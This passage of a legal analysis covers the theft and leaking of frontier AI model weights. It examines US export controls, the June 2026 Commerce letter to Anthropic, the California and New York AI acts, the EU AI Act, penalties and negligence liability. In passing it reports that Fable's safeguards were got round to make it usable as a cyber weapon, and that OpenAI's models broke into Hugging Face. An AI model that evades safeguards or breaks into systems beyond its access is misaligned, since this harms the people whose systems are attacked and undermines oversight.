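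The definition doesn't mention who posts the material or whether they had permission. On a literal reading, a thief who puts a model on a public website has published it, so the export rules no longer apply. A practical reason for this reading is that people who find something on the open internet usually can't tell how it got there. Judges also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

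The government could reply that stolen weights are never free of restrictions, because trade secret law and the developer's contracts still restrict their spread. The other examples in the definition, such as libraries, subscriptions and conferences, mostly involve people who meant to share their work. The literal reading also has the strange result that posting stolen weights for everyone may not count as an export, even though emailing them to one person in Beijing does.

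The literal reading still seems more likely to win, at least once large numbers of people can download the files. Officials have known about the problem since at least 2015, when the State Department proposed to say in its separate export rules for weapons that posting technical data without government permission does not put it in the public domain. It left that out when it revised its definitions the following year.

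Commerce can also write exceptions, as it did for certain gun files. Section 734.7(c) keeps these files under the EAR even after someone has posted them online. It covers software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, in an electronic format ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Commerce issued the rule in January 2020, but litigation delayed the change until the Ninth Circuit's ruling took effect on 26 May 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) then told people who wanted to post such files to apply to it for a licence.

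People load weights straight into a machine, as they do these gun files, so Commerce could write a similar exception for weights. That exception would face the free-speech objections raised in the *Defense Distributed* litigation. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Without such an exception, the export rules are most useful before a leak becomes public, for example against an employee who sends weights to a private server abroad.

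### The control on model weights

For a while, the EAR did list some model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly limited exports of AI chips. The rule also added an entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for unpublished ("closed") weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

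A common estimate of the computation used to train a language model is six operations for each parameter and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (65 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations

That is about 1/180 of the threshold, so the control would not have covered the best-known leak of weights. A model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

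The rule dealt with altered copies better than most of the remedies described so far. It covered weights produced abroad in facilities that used controlled American chips, and a note explicitly included fine-tuned or quantised weights, so changing the file would not have taken it outside the control. Faegre Drinker (2025) also describes a warning to American cloud companies to watch for US subsidiaries of foreign firms that train an advanced model and then take the weights.

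Commerce never enforced any of this. Compliance was due to start on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced plans to rescind the rule, and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But an announcement can't repeal a regulation. The text on weights was still in the EAR in August 2026, so a careful lawyer could not have told a client to ignore it completely.

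The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that ECCN 4E091 no longer exists. The most advanced closed weights are therefore probably now EAR99, the same category as most consumer goods, unless another entry covers them. The control list includes some software and technology for breaking into computers, but those entries are for specialised tools and may not cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

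A company can therefore generally send a frontier model's weights to an ordinary business in China without a licence. The Commerce Department can still change this for one company at a time, as it did in June 2026.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed letter" signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such letters impose a licence requirement on a named company without a published rule, and Commerce had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this one required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

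Mythos 5 had a limited release. Anthropic had offered Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, to the general public, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

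*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, that the government already knew about them, and that other public models could find them too.

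Commerce relied on two legal powers:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.** This lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The Act expressly mentions telling a person that they need a licence, but it refers to technologies that officials have identified through a process that includes public comment. A court would have had to decide whether Commerce could skip that process.
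- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR.** This lets BIS tell a person that they need a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The model's hacking ability makes the risk believable. But the letter covered foreign nationals of every country, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using this power so broadly.

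Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not cover Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Commerce withdrew the requirement.

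In the meantime, Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes litigation software, had sued the US government. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It filed its case on 23 June in federal court in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the directive, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to seek an injunction. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

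Companies usually challenge an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act as unreasonable or badly explained, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from that kind of review. Legion therefore had little choice but to argue mainly that the agency had acted outside the statute altogether, which is a harder claim to win. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* recounts, so no judge ruled on the letter.

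### Is remote use an export?

The strongest objection to the June letter was that using a model over the internet had never counted as exporting it. Companies read BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 as excluding remote use of software and computing power, as long as the foreign user couldn't download the software or obtain controlled technology. BIS still had the opinions on its website when it wrote to Anthropic.

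Rozenshtein separates three things Commerce might have wanted to control. The weights are the easiest to fit into export law, but controlling them would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them. Commerce could also try to control dangerous answers, such as working attack code, on the theory that the answers are technology. That theory would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block such answers. The third option, controlling access to the running model, has the weakest basis in existing law.

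This dispute matters much less after a leak, because someone who downloads the weights has received the files. In that respect, Commerce would have a stronger legal case against an uploader than it had against Anthropic. Enforcement would do less to stop the model being used, though, because nobody can switch off a copy in Shenzhen, whereas Anthropic could switch off its own models in an evening.

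An order like the June letter could even hinder the response to a leak. Unless it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as the second letter did for Mythos 5, it could cut off access for some of the people best able to recognise copies and work out what the leaked model can do.

Congress has considered giving the Commerce Department clear power over remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control a foreign person's use of American items over a network if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026), and it reached the Senate the next day. A similar Senate bill, introduced in December 2025, went to the Banking Committee. Neither bill appears to have passed the Senate by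 early December 2026, and both will lapse if they haven't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

Critics of the letter cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked this power. The bill is only modest evidence of this, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. For leaks, the bill would matter mainly if a company ran a leaked model on its own machines and sold access to customers abroad.

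The November 2026 rule covers remote access to chips, not to models. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. There is an exception for commercial recommendation systems. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

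In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint, but the new threshold is far too high to stop someone from running a single leaked model. At four bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model fits in the memory of eight H100s, about 1% of the threshold. The rule would do more to stop a large Chinese company from renting enough chips to retrain a leaked model or serve it to millions of people.

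### General Prohibition Ten and hosts

The tenth general prohibition in the EAR forbids anyone to sell, transfer, store, use, forward or "otherwise service" an item if they know that an export violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. No licence exception applies. Hosts store files and send them to users, so the prohibition seems to give Hugging Face or GitHub a strong reason to delete a leaked model.

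General Prohibition Ten applies only if the EAR still covers the weights, which may no longer be the case after a public upload, and if someone has violated the export rules. Theft alone isn't an export violation. If nobody needed a licence to send the weights abroad, the host can know about the theft and still not break the prohibition.

A letter to the developer probably wouldn't change this. A thief or host that never received the June letter would have a good argument that the letter didn't bind it. Commerce would have to write to the host as well, or publish a rule that applies to everyone. Commerce can use a temporary category, 0Y521, to control an item quickly while officials decide how to classify it permanently. Mayer Brown suggests using this category for AI models with dangerous abilities, and it would also suit a single leaked model if Commerce acted before the files became public.

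The host must also have "knowledge", which the EAR define broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer it from wilful blindness. A notice with matching hashes would help to prove that the host knew what the file was, but the host would also have to know about the export violation. Commerce could make that easy to show by announcing the violation publicly. In May 2025 it published guidance on how General Prohibition Ten applies to advanced Chinese AI chips, warning companies around the world about the risk of using them. It could publish a leaked model's hashes in the same way.

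Penalising a host for downloads has some precedent. In 2021 the German software company SAP agreed to pay more than $8 million to settle US claims that included thousands of downloads of its software by users in Iran. SAP had not blocked Iranian internet addresses. But it was distributing its own products to customers, whereas a model host usually doesn't know what its users have uploaded. A host fined by Commerce might also argue that Section 230 protects it, because that law's exception for federal enforcement covers only criminal cases.

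Read literally, General Prohibition Ten bars a host that knows about a violation from either keeping the file as evidence or deleting it, because the forbidden acts include "store", "remove" and "dispose of". Commerce is very unlikely to punish a host for deleting stolen weights, and its rules allow people who report a violation to ask for permission to deal with the item. A sensible host would cut off public access at once, then ask BIS before destroying its only copy.

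If the weights are already published, General Prohibition Seven may be more useful because it covers some items outside the EAR. It bars Americans and American companies from sending an item, or helping someone else send it, if they know, or BIS has told them, that this will support certain activities. These include chemical or biological weapons anywhere, and military intelligence in China or Russia. BIS could therefore warn an American host not to serve a leaked model to particular accounts linked to Chinese military intelligence. But BIS would struggle to justify treating every download that way, and an intelligence officer can easily use an anonymous account.

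### Penalties

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for ordinary trade secret theft, and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. As in criminal copyright cases, an uploader who didn't know the conduct was unlawful might have a defence, but a warning from the host or developer that mentioned the EAR would weaken it.

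Commerce can also impose civil penalties, generally without proving that the exporter knew about the rules. The maximum for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and it was $374,474 in 2025. The fixed sum matters more for a free download, because the transaction has no obvious price. If Commerce counted every download as a separate violation, the maximum for 1,000 downloads would be about $374 million. Commerce would be unlikely to seek that much from a hobbyist, but large companies do pay such amounts. In 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over its sales of hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei.

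The Commerce Department can also ban a violator from taking part in exports. A ban would have little effect on an anonymous uploader, but it could ruin a company that sells software or cloud services abroad. Foreign companies can face sanctions as well.

### A worked example

Suppose an employee steals the weights of a closed American model and gives a friend in Texas a drive containing them. Both are US citizens. The friend uploads the files to a public page on an American host, and ten minutes later someone in Shenzhen downloads them.

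Handing the drive to the friend is not an export, because the drive never leaves the country and no foreign person sees the contents. If the friend were a Chinese citizen without permanent residency, the handover could be a deemed export to China. Prosecutors can charge the theft as a trade secret crime either way.

The upload sends the file from one American to another but makes it available worldwide, so BIS would probably call it an export. The friend would answer that the same upload published the weights and took them outside the EAR. This answer would not work for an earlier private transfer to the person in Shenzhen, because the weights would not yet have been public.

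Then the host's server sends the files to China, which is plainly a transmission out of the United States. A court might consider both the host and the friend responsible for it. A separate section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) forbids causing or aiding a violation, which helps prosecutors make a case against the friend. The host knew nothing during those first ten minutes, so General Prohibition Ten doesn't apply to it yet.

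Finally, the government has to show that someone needed a licence. Under the rules in force in December 2026, it probably can't, unless the person in Shenzhen belonged to a restricted organisation or intended a forbidden use. If Commerce had kept and enforced ECCN 4E091, sending the weights to China before publication would have needed a licence, provided the model was above the threshold.

The downloader would need a licence to send the files to another country only if the EAR still covered them and required one for that transfer. US export rules apply to American technology abroad, but officials would struggle to enforce them in Shenzhen.

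The result depends mostly on what the Commerce Department did before the upload. The table covers a downloader who is an ordinary user with no link to a restricted organisation or use.

| What Commerce has done | Uploader in Texas | American host |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this model | Probably needs no licence | Probably needs no licence |
| Sent a letter to the developer only | Probably not bound by the letter | Probably not bound by the letter |
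| Sent a letter to the host | Not bound by the letter | Needs a licence, unless the upload published the weights |
| Listed the model in a public rule | Needs a licence, unless the upload published the weights | The same, and must stop serving the files once it knows of a violation |
| Listed the model and added an exception like the one for gun files | Needs a licence even after the files are public | The same, and must stop serving the files once it knows of a violation |

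## Penalties for a company that failed to secure its weights

A government that wants to penalise a developer after a leak has to show that the developer broke a legal duty, because being the victim of a theft is not an offence. The developer might have broken a new law on advanced AI, an older law about dealing honestly with consumers or investors, or the general duty to take reasonable care. The new American laws mostly require a company to publish a security plan and follow it, while the EU requires the company to secure its weights. The EU's maximum fines can also be hundreds of times larger.

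### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the rescinded export control. Most of its duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from people inside and outside the company. The developer can redact details that would help an attacker, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

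SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer could publish a weak framework, follow it, lose its weights and owe nothing. If it promised that two people would approve every copy of the weights and then broke that promise, the state could penalise it. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. The state can also penalise a developer for a materially false or misleading statement about its framework or how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

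The reporting duty does not cover most leaks, because stealing a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If thieves used a stolen model to empty thousands of bank accounts, the developer would not have to report the theft on this ground, though losses above $1 billion might count under another part of the definition.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents. Read literally, SB 53 therefore lets a developer wait until someone gets hurt before reporting that terrorists have stolen a model capable of helping them make a pathogen. Most developers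 would call the FBI anyway, but SB 53 would not penalise one that didn't.

Lawmakers created this gap late in the bill's passage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they amended the bill so that some kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The Act's section on whistleblowers has a broader definition, which includes thefts that lead to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the Act protects from retaliation, but it doesn't require the company to report anything.

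The maximum penalty is now $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. A developer that ignored its framework, lied about doing so and failed to report a fatal theft might therefore owe $3 million. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty applies only to large ones. The Act creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause, according to a press release from the bill's author in the California State Senate.

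### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so the state can't use it against a company that leaks a model in December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

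The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's thresholds and its definition of a reportable theft, so it has the same gap. It is stricter on timing, giving a developer 72 hours to report an incident after it determines that one has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. The second test stops a company from delaying its report by prolonging its investigation. A large developer must also describe its security practices "in detail", words that California's Act doesn't include.

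Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Legislature's *Violations* (2026). Private individuals can't sue under the Act, and a developer can still argue that someone else, such as the thief, was responsible for the harm.

The version that New York repealed would have dealt with leaks much better. Its text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, treated the theft or accidental release of a model's weights as a safety incident when it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

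A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could restore part of what the legislature took out. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets the office consider extra reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could try to require reports of every theft of weights, but developers would probably object that it can't use a rule to reverse the legislature's cuts.

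### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching it on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before the duty began.

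The Act doesn't define "adequate". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signatories must set a security goal that covers, at a minimum, insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. An earlier draft named level 3 on RAND's scale, which is roughly the same standard. The December report placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, which could cause them more legal trouble in the EU than in California.

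The code's recommended measures include encrypting stored weights, limiting who can read them, screening staff and hiring outsiders to test the defences. Signatories can use other measures if they achieve the same goal. Signatories don't have to protect a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

European law also goes further in making theft itself reportable, at least for signatories of the code. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but defines these by their results, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including the theft of weights, and allows five days for a first report, or two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and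 a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused to sign and could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a theft that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have fined anyone for poor model security. Article 55 applies only to models that companies put on the EU market, so a developer that used its most powerful model only internally would probably have no duty under it to protect that model, though SB 53's planning requirement would apply.

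### Has federal law displaced the state acts?

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any law that preempts SB 53. Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of bills updated in August, showed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns sexual images published without consent.

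In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress, using Justice Department lawsuits and the threat of withholding broadband money. An executive order can tell federal officials to sue California, but only a court or Congress can stop the state from enforcing SB 53.

Several proposals in Congress could change this:

- In June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
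- The draft Great American AI Act closely follows the state acts but allows penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.
- Obernolte's bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July.
- Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September.

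A federal duty of care would be the biggest change for leaks, depending on how Congress worded it, because a company could no longer comply just by following its own weak plan. But if Congress overrode state laws without creating a strong federal duty, the United States would have weaker rules than it has now.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), these companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely.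 They would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights.

Under the bill, the department could order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a system that might cause catastrophic harm. The company would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. The bill does not appear to have passed either house by early December, and it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't act.

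A kill switch would not stop anyone from running a leaked copy, though it could help in a case like the Mythos intrusion. The bill's requirements to report incidents and preserve evidence would be more useful after a leak, but the preserved weights would be another copy to guard.

### The senators' letter to Meta

No law of this kind existed when LLaMA leaked in 2023. The main official response in the United States was a letter sent to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June, three months after the leak, by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of a Senate subcommittee on technology. They argued that LLaMA had so few protections that Meta "should have known" it would spread widely, and accused Meta of apparently failing to carry out any meaningful risk assessment (Sen. Hawley's office, 2023).

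The senators gave Meta nine days to answer questions about security as well as misuse. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted those researchers, what safeguards it had used against public release, and whether it had sent takedown notices. They also asked whether Meta had considered alternatives, such as letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers, which would have avoided distributing the weights.

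Meta appears to have faced no sanction. A letter from two senators has no legal force unless their committee backs it with a subpoena, and they didn't accuse Meta of breaking a particular law. Six weeks later, Meta released the weights of its next model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. A penalty for failing to protect the first model would have looked odd after that. Regulators could face the same problem again, since a developer can lawfully publish the weights of most models.

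### Older laws on consumers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices against companies with poor security. *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) concerned a hotel company whose systems hackers had broken into three times, taking hundreds of thousands of guests' card details. A federal appeals court held that careless security could be an unfair practice, even though the company was itself a victim of crime.

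An unfairness claim over stolen weights would be harder for the FTC to bring than one over stolen card numbers. An unfair practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and stolen weights harm consumers only if someone later uses the model against them. The FTC would probably need evidence that the model was dangerous, such as the developer's own test results. A deception claim would be simpler if the company had greatly overstated its security to customers.

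The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation. Instead, it obtains an order requiring better security and can seek penalties if the company breaks it, up to $53,088 per violation in 2025. The total can be much larger, as when Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy order. The order also has to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to make its security reasonable without explaining what that meant.

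States have similar consumer laws. On 15 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The case isn't about stolen weights, but if Bonta wins, the state could try a similar claim against a developer that knew its most dangerous model was poorly guarded, before anyone is hurt.

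A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires a publicly traded company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The theft of a leading model would almost certainly be material. Google's parent company might therefore have to tell investors about a theft that it didn't have to report to California. The US attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. The delay would give the developer time to have copies removed.

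The rule doesn't cover private companies, but the ban on securities fraud does. The SEC and investors could sue a private developer that raised money while hiding a theft. SEC penalties for poor disclosure have been modest. In 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million for misleading investors about intrusions into its systems. The SEC also sued SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. A judge dismissed most of that case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025.

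### Negligence suits

If a criminal used a leaked model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient died because doctors couldn't see her records, her family could sue the developer for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her death. No American court appears to have held a developer liable for harm done with stolen weights.

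Courts don't normally require people to protect strangers from criminals, but California's stolen-vehicle cases suggest a possible exception. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the state's supreme court held that a driver who left her key in the ignition was not responsible when a thief crashed the car into someone. In *Palma v. U.S. Industrial Fasteners* (1984), it let a case go ahead against a company that had left a large truck unlocked overnight in a high-crime area with the keys inside. Theft was more likely there, and an unskilled driver is more dangerous in a large truck than in a car. A restricted AI model resembles the truck, especially if the developer restricted it because criminals might misuse it.

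The next obstacle to holding the company liable is that a criminal chose to cause the harm. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued companies that made the fertiliser in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled against them because the bombers' crime, not the sale of fertiliser, was the legal cause of the deaths. But a court can still hold a defendant responsible if the risk of that kind of crime is the reason the defendant had to be careful. This exception fits weights fairly well, since preventing misuse is one of the main reasons for guarding them.

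Even then, the family would have to prove that the developer's poor security led to the attack. They would need evidence that the attacker used the leaked model, but a copy on a private computer sends no logs to the developer. They would also have to show that the attack would have failed without it, and the developer would answer that a freely available model could have served as well. Finally, they would have to show that reasonable security would have stopped the theft, which is plausible if an employee walked out with an unencrypted drive but much less so if a foreign intelligence service broke in.

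Victims who lost only money may also be unable to recover it. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's supreme court refused to let local businesses recover lost income after a huge gas leak, because the leak hadn't injured them or damaged their property. A shop that lost a week's sales when a leaked model disabled its payment provider would probably lose its claim for the same reason.

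SB 53 and the RAISE Act still allow these lawsuits. The security plans the laws require could help plaintiffs, because a developer that broke its own published rule would struggle to convince a jury that it had been careful.

### The largest possible fines

The table compares the maximum penalties for a company with $10 billion in worldwide annual revenue. The figures for the two federal proposals are based on a 30-day violation. The export penalties described earlier are separate because they apply to unlawful transfers, not poor security.

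| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | 0.01% |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 0.01%, then 0.03% |
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | $300 million | 3% |
| FTC order | In force | Usually nothing for a first violation of the law; $53,088 for each violation of an order, at 2025 rates | No overall limit |
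| Great American AI Act | Draft | $30 million, at $1 million a day | 0.3% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation | Bill | $60 million, at $2 million a day | 0.6% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying a shutdown order | Bill | $600 million, at $20 million a day | 6% |

A company that earns about $10 billion a year makes $1 million in about 53 minutes. At $1 million per violation, California would have to prove 300 separate violations to match the EU's maximum fine for a company of that size.

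Daily penalties work best against a company that keeps refusing to do something. After 15 days, the penalties for defying a shutdown order would exceed the EU's maximum. A theft can be over in an hour, so the total would depend on whether the violation is considered to be the theft itself or the months of poor security before it.

### Do penalties improve security?

The case for penalties is that a developer doesn't pay for most of the harm a leak does to other people, so it will spend too little on preventing one. Suppose better security would cost $50 million a year and cut the annual chance of a serious leak from 5% to 2%. If a leak would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business, better security would save it an average of $30 million a year, so the developer won't buy it. If the leak would also do $5 billion of damage to the public, better security would be worth $180 million a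 year to the developer and the public combined, so the developer ought to buy it.

If every leak led to a $1 million fine, better security would save the developer only another $30,000 a year. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue would add $9 million to the savings, which is still too little to make the developer buy the better security. That would take a fine of about $670 million. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the American penalties are too small to change what a large company spends. The penalties may still change how it behaves, because executives dislike investigations and customers notice them.

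The case against penalties is that they give a company a reason to hide a leak or avoid looking for one. In 2016 hackers took data about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 to delete it and keep quiet, and the public didn't learn of the theft for a year. States later made the company pay $148 million. Secrecy would do more damage after a model leak, since hosts and other developers can't look for copies of weights they don't know have leaked.

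A developer can also hide the theft of a model more easily than a bank can hide the theft of card numbers, because there may be no customers complaining about strange payments. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service that wants to keep the theft secret, the developer may be the only other party that knows.

This objection is a good reason to punish failure to report a theft more heavily than weak security. SB 53 does the opposite for most leaks. It doesn't require developers to report a theft that hasn't injured anyone, yet it lets the state penalise a developer whose report reveals that it ignored its own plan. Lawmakers could require companies to report every theft of a frontier model's weights within a day or two, reduce the penalty for those that report promptly, and reserve the largest fines for concealment. American aviation regulators similarly let pilots who promptly report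 an accidental violation avoid a penalty in most cases.

Confidentiality would also help, and California and New York already exempt incident reports from their public records laws. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta proposed protecting AI companies from antitrust claims when they share information about security risks in good faith. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) counts copying weights as such a risk if it could help someone build weapons or would benefit a hostile state. Under such a rule, a developer that had lost a model could send its rivals the files' hashes and a description of the attack without worrying that regulators would accuse them of collusion.

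## When executives can be charged or fined

US law doesn't make it a crime for an executive to lose a model's weights through ordinary carelessness. The hacking and trade secret offences require knowledge or intent, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalise the company, not its executives. The main exception, 18 U.S.C. 793(f), punishes gross negligence but covers only national defence information. An executive who hides a leak or lies about it faces a much greater risk of being charged or fined.

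Executives could face state homicide charges if people die, but this is a remote possibility. In 2020 the Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its neglected equipment started a wildfire, but prosecutors charged no executives. A case over leaked weights would be harder, because a criminal would have chosen to misuse the model.

### Concealing a leak: Joe Sullivan

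Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, was the first corporate official to face criminal charges over the handling of a hack, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* (2024). In October 2016 hackers found login keys in Uber's private GitHub account and used them to download its data. The FTC was already investigating Uber over a very similar 2014 breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency about encryption.

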